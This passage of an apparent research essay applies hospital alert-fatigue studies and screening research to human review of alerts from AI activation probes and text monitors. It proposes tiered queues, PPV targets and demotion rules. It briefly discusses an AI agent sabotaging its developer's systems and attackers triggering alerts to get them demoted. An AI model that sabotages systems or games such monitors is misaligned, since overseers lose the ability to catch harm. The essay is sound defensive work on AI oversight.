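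SCREEN, a randomised trial that Arabi and others published in 2025, avoids some of these problems. It covered 60,055 admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. An alert appeared if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: abnormal breathing rate, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The researchers turned on the alerts ward by ward in a random order, while the software ran silently on the remaining wards.

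On wards where the alerts were visible, nurses and physicians each acknowledged them for almost three-quarters of the patients who triggered them, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, another summary, reports that physicians judged sepsis to be present in about a third of cases. Acknowledging an alert may only mean clicking on it, but staff also gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of the patients who triggered alerts on these wards, compared with 6.8% of similar patients on wards where the alerts were hidden.

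After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The unadjusted death rates were almost the same, 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. Adjustment was necessary because wards gained the alerts at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the 15% figure depends on how well the researchers did it. Some harms increased with the alerts, including cardiac-arrest calls and new use of dialysis.

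In SCREEN, patients with no documented infection also benefited. An alert that was wrong about sepsis could still bring a nurse to someone who was seriously ill, so the alerts' PPV for sepsis understated their value. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a probe's flag for hacking might find no attack but discover an agent deleting the wrong files.

| System | Share of alerts that were true | Response | Patient outcomes |
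|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | 7–14% of flagged visits | 13% acknowledged at one health system, according to Mirugwe | Not measured by Wong and colleagues |
| Epic, second version | 13–26% of flagged visits; 3–5% of alerts within 12 hours | Not measured | Not measured |
| TREWS | 38% of evaluated alerts | 89% evaluated | Lower mortality after prompt confirmation (association) |
| SCREEN | About a third | Acknowledged for about 73% of patients | Lower mortality after adjustment; no unadjusted difference |

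Other trials give mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two randomised studies in which alerts led to faster treatment. In one, an alert that also notified a pharmacist reduced the median wait for antibiotics to 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0. In the other, from Thailand, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) includes one randomised trial that found lower mortality and another that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it examined. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts, but this too is an association.

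### A target for AI review

None of this clinical research supports a universal PPV threshold. To find one, researchers would have to vary the PPV while keeping the staff, workload and consequences the same. The sepsis systems differ in all of these, and in what their developers counted as a response. Three systems and one second-hand figure are also too little evidence to infer a trend from the table's response rates, which range from 13% acknowledged to 89% evaluated.

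Some people keep reading alerts even when far fewer of them lead to action. The pharmacists in Leuven kept reviewing overridden alerts for two years, although only 3.2% led to a recommendation. Reviewing them was part of their job, whereas prescribers get alerts in the middle of other work.

The sepsis studies show that busy clinicians can respond to most alerts even when only about a third are true. A PPV of one third is therefore a reasonable first target for a developer, though not a minimum. The two-monitor cascade in the earlier example would exceed this target with a PPV of 45%, but its PPV would fall to 1.6% if the text monitor repeated half of the probe's false alarms.

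A review may be worth doing when 1% of alerts are true, while clinicians have been seen to respond when a third are. People may therefore ignore many alerts between these two rates that they ought to open. Making each review quicker would lower C and might also make people more willing to start. Telling reviewers how often the alerts are true could also help. Schuler describes a 2009 experiment by Wang and others in which people used a combat-identification aid more appropriately after learning its PPV. But reviewers who hear only that 0.9% of alerts are true might reasonably conclude that the alerts are not worth opening, so the developer should also explain what could happen if they miss a real case.

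The alternative is to filter more and accept missing some bad sessions. In the example, adding the text monitor cuts the true alerts from nine a day to about eight. If reviewers then opened 73% of the remaining alerts, in line with the acknowledgement rate in SCREEN, they would see about six bad sessions a day. To see as many without the text monitor, they would have to open about 660 of the probe's 1,009 daily alerts. At 50 alerts a day each, that would take 13 or 14 people, while one person could handle the filtered alerts with time to spare.

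## Do severity levels and forced responses protect the serious alerts?

A developer with too many alerts can sort them into severity levels and handle each level differently. Many hospitals use this practice, called tiering. They hope prescribers will respond to the few most serious alerts even if they dismiss many of the others.

*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes an alert system used at 31 primary care practices of Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. The software compared each new drug with the patient's current drugs and assigned any interaction to one of three severity levels.

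| Level | What the software did | Alerts in a year | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked the order until the clinician stopped one of the drugs | 73 (0.4%) | 100% |
| 2 | Interrupted the clinician, who could continue after giving a reason | 3,770 (22.7%) | 46% |
| 3 | Showed a note on the prescribing screen that needed no response | 12,760 (76.9%) | Not reported |

Level 1 is a hard stop, an alert that blocks the action until someone meets a set condition. Partners reserved it for drug pairs that a patient should never take together, such as sildenafil (Viagra) and the nitrates prescribed for chest pain. The software gave clinicians no way to refuse these alerts, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't show that they agreed with them.

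### The same alerts with and without tiers

The main evidence for tiering is a 2009 study by Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service from February 2004 to February 2005. Only one displayed its alerts by severity.

| | Without tiers | With tiers |
|---|---|---|
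| Number of alerts | 39,474 | 31,876 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 10% | 29% |
| Accepted, most severe | 34% | 100% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 10% | 29% |

The hard stop explains the 100% but not the overall difference, since the most severe alerts were only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009). The moderately severe alerts are more informative because clinicians could refuse them at both hospitals, yet accepted almost three times as many at the hospital with tiers.

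Clinicians whose alerts had no tiers accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones, so many of them must have recognised the more dangerous combinations without help from the display. But they still continued with about two-thirds of the orders that the other hospital's software would have blocked.

Paterno and colleagues didn't assign hospitals or clinicians to the two designs at random, so differences in staff, patients or the rest of the ordering software could explain part of the gap. They also measured whether clinicians accepted the alerts, but not whether accepting them was right. Sources disagree about whether the untiered alerts interrupted clinicians. The newsletter describes alerts that didn't, whereas in Paterno's 2006 description of Partners' older untiered software, every alert required a response. If the newsletter is right, the gap may be due more to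 interrupting clinicians than to sorting alerts by severity.

Brigham and Women's Hospital, which belongs to the same group, made the opposite change in 2015. It replaced its tiered outpatient software with a commercial system in which alerts of every level interrupted the doctor, no alert blocked an order, and one click could dismiss several alerts at once. Interaction alerts that interrupted the doctor rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of moderate ones from 29.3% to 7.5%.

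The new system covered many more drug pairs, some of them less important, but acceptance also fell for pairs that were in both systems. Acceptance of the alert for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the anticoagulant warfarin, which doctors could override in either system, fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. Nine months later the hospital switched off the lowest severity level, which halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. The number of alerts therefore seems to have mattered less than how the system presented them. The loss of tiers may not explain the drop, because the new system also showed its alerts later, when the doctor had finished the order and was about to sign it.

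### Interrupting people less often

Shah and colleagues tested a reduced set of alerts at 31 practices in the Boston area, with only critical and high-severity alerts interrupting the clinician. They published the results in 2006, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises them in *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*. Over six months the software produced 18,115 alerts, of which 5,182 interrupted the clinician. Clinicians accepted 67% of the interrupting alerts.

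This rate is high, but the study had no comparison group, and its alerts covered more than drug interactions. The accepted alerts were only about 19% of all the alerts the software produced, so much of the improvement over other hospitals may come from calculating the rate on fewer alerts. When clinicians overrode an alert, the most common reason (42%) was that they were switching the patient from one drug to the other, much as in the false anticoagulant alerts in Leuven.

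*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), a broader review of 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017, was less encouraging about tiers. Neither tiering alerts nor requiring a reason for an override appeared to raise acceptance. The only change that did was dividing alerts between pharmacists and prescribers by role.

This conflicts with the Boston result less than it seems to. Hussain and colleagues excluded hard stops, as well as studies that changed a whole alert system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts. They therefore tested whether tiering raises acceptance overall, and a hospital could protect its serious alerts without raising overall acceptance. They also had only 22 studies with comparable measurements, from hospitals that differed in many other ways. Counting changes that doctors made after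 closing an alert roughly doubled the acceptance rate in the three studies that measured it both ways.

Severity labels alone seem to have little effect on which alerts clinicians accept. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) covers 233,537 alerts that 2,872 clinicians in three US states received from one prescribing system. The clinicians accepted 9.2% of interaction alerts and, according to the newsletter, were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity ones. In the Boston comparison, by contrast, the levels differed in what the clinician had to do.

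### Making people answer

Hospitals can require clinicians to respond to an alert when its label is easy to ignore. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested this on orders that combined warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers, which together can cause bleeding. Some clinicians got an alert that they had to answer, and the rest got a commercial alert that they could ignore. Requiring an answer did not improve the results. Clinicians responded as intended 25% of the time with the alert they had to answer, compared with 28% with the commercial alert.

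The answers people give aren't very reliable either. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which prescribers overrode alerts and said they would monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 36% of those cases. Some monitoring may have gone unrecorded, but a hospital that counted every such promise as a good response would probably overestimate its safety.

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wanted to override an alert about a contraindicated pair of drugs had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%) in a year. When the software prompted them for a reason, nearly all of them chose "others".

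Those doctors can't have overlooked the alert, since they had to make a phone call to override it. Nasuhara and colleagues found no harm in the patients' records from the interactions, which suggests that many of the overrides were reasonable, though 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare injury. The call may still have been useful if it let the doctor talk through the case with a pharmacist. The software recorded when pharmacists issued passwords but not what they and the doctors discussed.

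### A block that delayed treatment

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a stricter alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert stopped clinicians from ordering warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. It described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one kind of pneumonia, so the researchers called it a nearly hard stop.

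The trial randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians either to this alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. A response counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The alert group succeeded after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), and the pharmacist group after 20 of 148 orders that would have set off the alert (13.5%). The measure may favour the alert, since a pharmacist's call could take longer than ten minutes to change an order. The success rate declined steadily after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

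The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin for one and three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot caused by the delays. But these were four of only 52 patients in that group whose orders set off the alert, a large share, and the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The same board had originally questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

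Strom and Schinnar couldn't tell whether the alert did more good than harm, because they hadn't checked how much bleeding it prevented. Powers and others at Yale later reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises their 2018 review. Hard stops worked better than alerts that users could override in three of four direct comparisons, but none of those studies compared patient injuries either.

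Some clinicians in the Yale review found ways around the blocks. In one hospital, they avoided a note template because it required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could continue. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In one study, users accepted the blocks, which the researchers attributed to how rarely the blocks appeared.

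### How tiers stop working

Tiering depends on keeping the top level small, because a label that appears on most alerts can't help anyone choose between them. At the Partners clinics, the top level held 0.4% of interaction alerts, but in the three-state study, most interaction alerts were high-severity. In Leuven, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, Van De Sijpe and colleagues traced half of those alerts to one combination of drugs. One bad rule can therefore produce many of the alerts in a level that experts have chosen with care.

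Experts also disagree about which alerts belong at the highest severity level. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* (McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues, 2016) found no common standard across hospitals. An expert panel described in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* agreed that severity should reflect the risk of a combination relative to its benefit. But the companies that supply interaction lists don't know the patient, so they can only rate generic situations. One panellist thought that an interaction should count as more severe if a safer drug is readily available, because there is less reason to take the risk. By that definition, the same interaction could belong to different levels in two hospitals.

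The usual remedy for a system with too many alerts is to remove the lower severity levels, but this also removes some true alerts. An expert panel that estimated the benefits of outpatient prescribing alerts in 2006 concluded that 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented. A hospital that kept only those alerts would fail to prevent the other 40%. Removing alerts also doesn't guarantee much better responses to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that when one urban medical centre cut the share of orders producing any medication alert from 25.6% to 16.0%, acceptance rose but remained low.

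Moving an alert to a display that doesn't interrupt can have nearly the same effect as removing it. The newsletter cites a study by Lo and colleagues in which passive reminders about laboratory tests failed to increase testing. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to interrupting alerts, and advised against switching them off. Hussain and colleagues give an extreme case from aviation. Before a 1997 plane crash, control tower staff disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

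### How bad, and how likely

A severity level should indicate how much harm a true alert would involve, not how likely the alert is to be true. The two are easy to confuse, and Hussain and colleagues describe tiered alarms in other industries as showing "the likelihood or severity" of an event. In medicine, *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* calls for a common system that classifies both the severity of an interaction and the quality of the evidence for it.

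An activation monitor makes the confusion more likely because its single score reflects how closely a request resembles the harmful training examples, regardless of how severe the harm would be. For example, a probe might give a very high score to a crude attempt to steal one person's password and a middling score to an obscure question that could be a step towards poisoning a water supply.

| | Share of such alerts that are true | Loss if true | Average loss per alert |
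|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| Water supply | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |

Sorting these alerts by score would put the password theft first, although the other kind of alert has more than 20 times as much at stake on average. It would be better for the developer to set the severity of each kind of harm in advance, and to identify the kind with either a separate probe for each or a text monitor. The developer can then estimate confidence in an alert from reviewers' past verdicts on alerts of the same kind with similar scores. The probe's own probability can't replace this estimate, because it depends on how common harmful cases were in the training data.

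### A four-level scheme for an activation monitor

The scheme below applies these findings to the service with a million sessions a day. The probe flags 1,009 sessions, and the text monitor forwards 18 of them, eight of which are true positives. The hospital studies support parts of the scheme, but none involved AI monitors, so applying any of it to people who review AI alerts is an inference.

| Level | What happens | PPV target | Alert budget | Rule for demotion |
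|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic hold | The system pauses the session and a reviewer decides within 30 minutes | At least 50% | 4 a day | To level 2 if fewer than 10 of the last 20 were true |
| 2. Timed review | The session continues and a reviewer decides the same day | At least a third | 20 a day | To level 3 if fewer than 5 of the last 50 were true |
| 3. Weekly sample | A reviewer reads a random sample of flags that the text monitor cleared | Below 1%; promote if higher | 100 a week | To level 4 if the last 300 were all false and the harm is minor |
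| 4. Log only | The system stores the flag for later investigations | None | None | – |

Suppose four of the 18 alerts go to level 1 and three of them are true, a PPV of 75%. The other 14 go to level 2, where five are true, a PPV of 36%. Both levels meet their targets. Including the weekly sample, reviewers would read about 226 cases a week. One person reading 50 a day could finish them in less than five days, but several people would have to share the work because holds can happen at any hour.

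The small budget for automatic holds has the best clinical support. Four holds among 1,009 flags is 0.4%, the same share as level 1 alerts at the Partners clinics. The time limit is a response to the delays in Philadelphia. A security team fighting a break-in may send requests that look like an attack, and a three-day hold could do more damage than the probe prevents. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the system should page someone else. OpenAI already uses a 30-minute limit for suspect activity in its training runs, and the classifier in Claude Code blocks commands without waiting for a person.

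The 50% target is a judgement. If H is the cost of delaying a harmless user and L is the loss that would occur before a person could step in, a hold is worthwhile when

PPV × L > (1 − PPV) × H

With H at $1,000 and L at $10,000, this requires a PPV of only about 9%. The stricter target is meant to ensure that reviewers and users keep taking holds seriously. For a catastrophic harm, the developer could accept a much lower PPV, but it should put those alerts in a separate queue so that they don't lead reviewers to expect false alarms in the other holds.

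**Timed review.** The target of a third comes from the sepsis alerts that clinicians answered most of the time. The target applies to the whole queue, so the queue can keep a dangerous but uncertain kind of alert alongside more accurate ones. The budget and the same-day limit are inferences from what one reviewer could read carefully. The painkiller trial and the experience in Hokkaido suggest that making reviewers pick a reason from a list before dismissing an alert would help little.

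Clinical evidence suggests that people ignore passive notes, so the scheme makes reading a weekly sample of the flags that the text monitor clears a scheduled task. The use of sampling is an inference, not a clinical finding. Only about one in 1,100 cleared flags is true, so a sample of 100 a week would include a true one about every 11 weeks and catch very few of them overall. It could show that a filter had started to fail badly, for example if a change to the text monitor raised the share of true flags among those it clears to 5%.

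If three weeks of sampling turned up no true case, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the flags are true. At $100 a review, the developer could then stop reading them if a missed case costs at most $10,000. If a missed case costs $1 million, the developer would need to see about 30,000 false flags in a row before stopping. The developer should therefore keep sampling flags for serious kinds of harm indefinitely.

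The **log-only** level is for harms so small that reviewing the alerts would not be worth the reviewers' time even if every alert were true. Investigators can search the log after an incident, but a logged flag should not count as oversight.

The demotion rules follow the practice of a hospital in Shanxi, China. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2016) reports that doctors at the hospital overrode only 15% of alerts over about 18 months. Doctors could accept or override each alert, and pharmacists could raise a rule's threshold, rewrite the rule or turn it off if it kept producing unreasonable alerts. One rule about how much fluid to mix with a stomach drug produced 1,261 alerts, and doctors overrode 98.3% of them. The pharmacists thought many of these alerts were false because patients with heart or kidney failure need less fluid, so the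 hospital considered adding that information to the rules.

The scheme's exact cut-offs are inferences, but we can calculate how they would behave. In any one batch of 20 independent holds, a kind of alert with a true PPV of 75% would produce fewer than ten true cases only about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 99% for a kind with a true PPV of 25%.

Demotion should depend on whether alerts were true, not on how often reviewers dismiss them, and a second reviewer should recheck some of the verdicts. If dismissals counted, tired reviewers could demote a good alert by repeatedly dismissing it. An attacker could also send many harmless requests designed to set off a particular alert, to get the developer to demote it. A person should therefore investigate why the alerts were false before demoting them, and a sudden rise in their number should be a reason to delay the decision.

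## Would dedicated reviewers do better than busy prescribers?

Most of the hospital evidence concerns people who were busy with something else when the alert appeared. A doctor writing a prescription wants to finish it, and the alert questions a decision the doctor has just made. The main objection to using override rates to predict how a reviewer of AI alerts will behave is that the reviewer has neither problem. But the reviewer may also know less about the case and have to read alerts for hours. The effects in the last column are inferences.

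| Prescriber | AI reviewer | Likely effect on the AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The alert interrupts another task | Alerts wait in a queue | Opens more alerts and spends longer on each |
| Wrote the order in question | Didn't write or request the action | Is readier to call it a mistake |
| Knows the patient | May have only a transcript | Makes more errors in both directions |
| Sees alerts among other work | May read alerts all day | Loses attention more easily |
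| Can change the order at once | May have to stop someone else's work | Is slower to act on a true alert |

Breast screening offers some support for the first row. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* cites research in which reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches reduced the number of women recalled for further tests without changing the number of cancers found. The other rows don't all support the same answer, so a better guide is how people perform when reviewing is their job.

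### Pharmacists who check other people's overrides

The pharmacists in Leuven who reviewed overrides are the closest hospital equivalent to people reviewing alerts from AI monitors, since they worked through a list and had not written the orders. Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that the service, including other medication checks, took half of one full-time post. The 14,320 reviews averaged about 23 per working day.

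Few of the reviews led to a recommendation, but doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations they received, compared with the 11.8% of software alerts they had initially accepted. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the pharmacists wrote only about cases they thought mattered. But every recommendation concerned an alert that a prescriber had already overridden, so a pharmacist's message usually worked after the software's alert had failed.

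After a pharmacist reviewed an override, the system also kept the same alert for that patient off the pharmacists' list for 14 days.

We don't know how many dangerous overrides the pharmacists missed, because the records include only those they caught. To measure misses, researchers need cases they already know to be dangerous or not.

### Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage-screening task, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to between 30% and 40% when researchers changed only how common the targets were.

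In the most relevant test, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a Boston hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case during normal work. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where 50% showed cancer.

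| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Chance could explain the difference in false alarms, but probably not the difference in misses. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to readers who were looking for them.

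Besides the share of cancers, the two settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so rarity is the more likely cause. They couldn't test this more directly by raising the share of cancers in the clinic to half, because radiologists would notice at once.

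Airport screeners also miss many prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests at a European airport, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners missed about 21%. They were trained professionals who rotated off the X-ray position about every 20 minutes, and the airport was already adding fake threats to 2.9% of bag images, partly to make targets less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other reports of miss rates as high as 95%, so the rate clearly depends heavily on the airport and the difficulty of the test.

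Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how the rarity of targets affects people's judgments. Rarity had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from harmless items, but it greatly changed how much evidence they wanted before calling something a target. Professionals showed this effect about as strongly as novices. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled estimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

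It is usually sensible to demand more evidence when targets are rare. Someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer, for example, should probably doubt it. But this caution becomes a problem when missing a target does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with cancer or an AI agent sabotaging its developer's systems.

Feedback can make the problem worse. People who were told after every decision whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a target than people who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this is because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that an item was harmless. Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In some experiments, people sorting items one at a time into two categories began to include more doubtful items in a category as it became rarer.

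Judging flagged transcripts may resemble that sorting task more than a search through X-rays, so we can't assume that reviewers will become too reluctant to confirm flags. If they rarely learn the truth about a case, they might instead start confirming flags they would once have dismissed. A developer could check for a shift in either direction by giving reviewers the same set of borderline cases every few months.

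### What machine sorting does for the reviewer

If reviewers miss true cases because those cases are rare, a cascade should help by making them more common in the queue. In the running example, 0.9% of the probe's alerts are true, and adding a text monitor raises this share to 45%. Those shares are close to the 1% and 50% that Evans and colleagues compared, so the miss rates they found give a rough idea of the benefit.

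| | True alerts a day | Miss rate | True alerts recognised a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9 | 30% | 6.3 |
| Probe and text monitor | 8.1 | 12% | 7.1 |

Reviewers would recognise more bad sessions with the text monitor, even though fewer would reach them. Mammogram readers are only a stand-in for people reading transcripts, but even if rarity affected transcript reviewers much less, the gain would make up for the one bad session in ten that the text monitor loses. Reviewers' miss rate would have to be only about eight percentage points lower with the sorted queue.

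Even when a high share of alerts are true, alerts about the most serious events can be rare. Suppose most of the eight true alerts each day concern stolen passwords, and a sabotage attempt reaches the queue once a year. At 18 alerts a day, about one alert in 6,600, or 0.015%, would concern sabotage.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied targets nearly that rare, using data from millions of searches in a smartphone game where players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players had to find 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items on only 27% of their appearances, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff thinks players adjusted to how often each item appeared and gave the rarest ones low priority.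 If so, finding plenty of stolen passwords wouldn't keep a reviewer alert to sabotage.

Players may also have missed the rare items because they had few chances to learn what those items looked like, and because nobody's safety depended on finding them. People who review an AI monitor's alerts have another advantage, because an alert can name the suspected harm, whereas the players had to keep 78 items in mind. A separate queue for the most serious kinds of alert, with reviewers trained on past or simulated examples, would use that advantage, though nearly every alert in the queue might still be false.

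Telling reviewers that a rare case would be catastrophic may not be enough to keep them looking for it. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) told professional screeners before a test how common threats would be. Their willingness to report a threat still shifted early in the session, as they experienced the actual rate.

### Attention over a shift

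Reviewers' attention may also fade during a long session. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch a display for occasional simple signals, and their performance often declines after 15 to 20 minutes. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work, and Buser thinks the limit probably comes from that research.

Those experiments may exaggerate the danger for reviewers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that their participants look for signals that vanish, so a moment's distraction can make them miss one entirely. But a mammogram or a transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

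Buser tested 71 professional screeners on an hour of X-ray images. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the others worked straight through. Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless bags, and the breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress. Even in the less demanding version of the test, one image in eight contained a threat, so the result may not hold for a queue where nearly everything is harmless.

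In a four-month field study, Buser let 22 screeners at an international airport work in sessions of up to an hour in a room away from the checkpoint. They chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average. The share of fake threats they caught fell during a session only when they were viewing many images a minute. Because they could stop when they felt tired, the longest sessions probably came from people who were coping well. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser reviews, found that detection fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute.

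These declines are much smaller than the fall from about 17% to 5% among the Claude Code testers, who had a coding task to finish. This fits the idea that people stay more attentive when checking is their job, though the tasks also differ in most other ways.

Whether screeners caught a fake threat depended more on who was screening than on how long they had been working. In the field study, differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in detection, while time on task, workload, time of day and the date together explained 1.8%. A developer might therefore gain more from choosing and training reviewers well than from a strict rota.

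Mammogram readers also recall slightly more women for further tests just after a rest. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012), Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of at least an hour than in the next ten. Rested readers may have found more cancers, or they may only have been more cautious, since most recalled women turn out to be healthy.

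For AI review, the airport results suggest limiting reviewers' pace before limiting their hours. Screeners in the field study thought about half an hour was ideal and found it hard to continue after about 40 minutes, which is a reasonable starting point for session length. Rotating reviewers to other work may be worthwhile for their comfort alone, but the laboratory test gives no reason to expect them to catch more.

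### A second pair of eyes

In England's breast screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms separately. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Readers usually work through batches of 30 to 50 women and spend only about half a minute on each.

Some cancers are hard for everyone to spot, so a second reader helps less than if the readers' misses were independent. With independent misses, two readers who each miss 30% of cancers would together miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But of the 15 cancers that radiologists in the Boston clinic missed, eight were also missed by at least one of the six laboratory readers, even though half the laboratory cases had cancer.

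People may also work less hard when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested for this in two experiments with simulated mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first's marks, neither slacked, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see the marks searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, and these pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

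Results from real work are less encouraging. Cymek reviews studies of double reading in mammography. Some found a small gain in detection, while others found no gain or one outweighed by the extra false alarms. In one experiment with a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring the same system at the same time together checked hardly more of its decisions than one person working alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter the low-prevalence effect, including working in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

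An AI service could add double reading with the least extra work by rechecking only the alerts that the first reviewer dismisses. With the text monitor in place, a reviewer who missed 12% of the true alerts but judged the harmless ones correctly would dismiss about 11 alerts a day, one of them true. A second reviewer who received only those would know that a colleague had cleared them all, and only 9% would be true, compared with 45% of all alerts. Both facts would make the second reviewer more likely to clear them again. Mixing in the seven alerts that the first reviewer confirmed, and hiding the first reviewer's verdicts on all of them, would avoid both problems but add seven reviews a day.

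### Reviewing the work of an AI agent

An X-ray screener can see the whole bag at once, but a reviewer of an AI agent may have to reconstruct hours of work. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the allowed margin, so the researchers at first counted it as a success. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

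Another error they discussed is even harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. To catch either mistake, a reviewer must know how the analysis should be done, and a dedicated reviewer who handles flags from many fields often won't know that.

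Reading every log in full would take too long to be a practical substitute for that knowledge. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Fifty such logs would take 25 hours. The 50 alerts a day assumed in the running example are therefore realistic only if the reviewer can judge most cases from a short extract.

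One researcher in the laboratory had found a shortcut for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he first looked at a graph of both. If the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong and he could stop there. But the graph would not have revealed labels that were off by one frame, so work that passes this kind of quick check may still be wrong.

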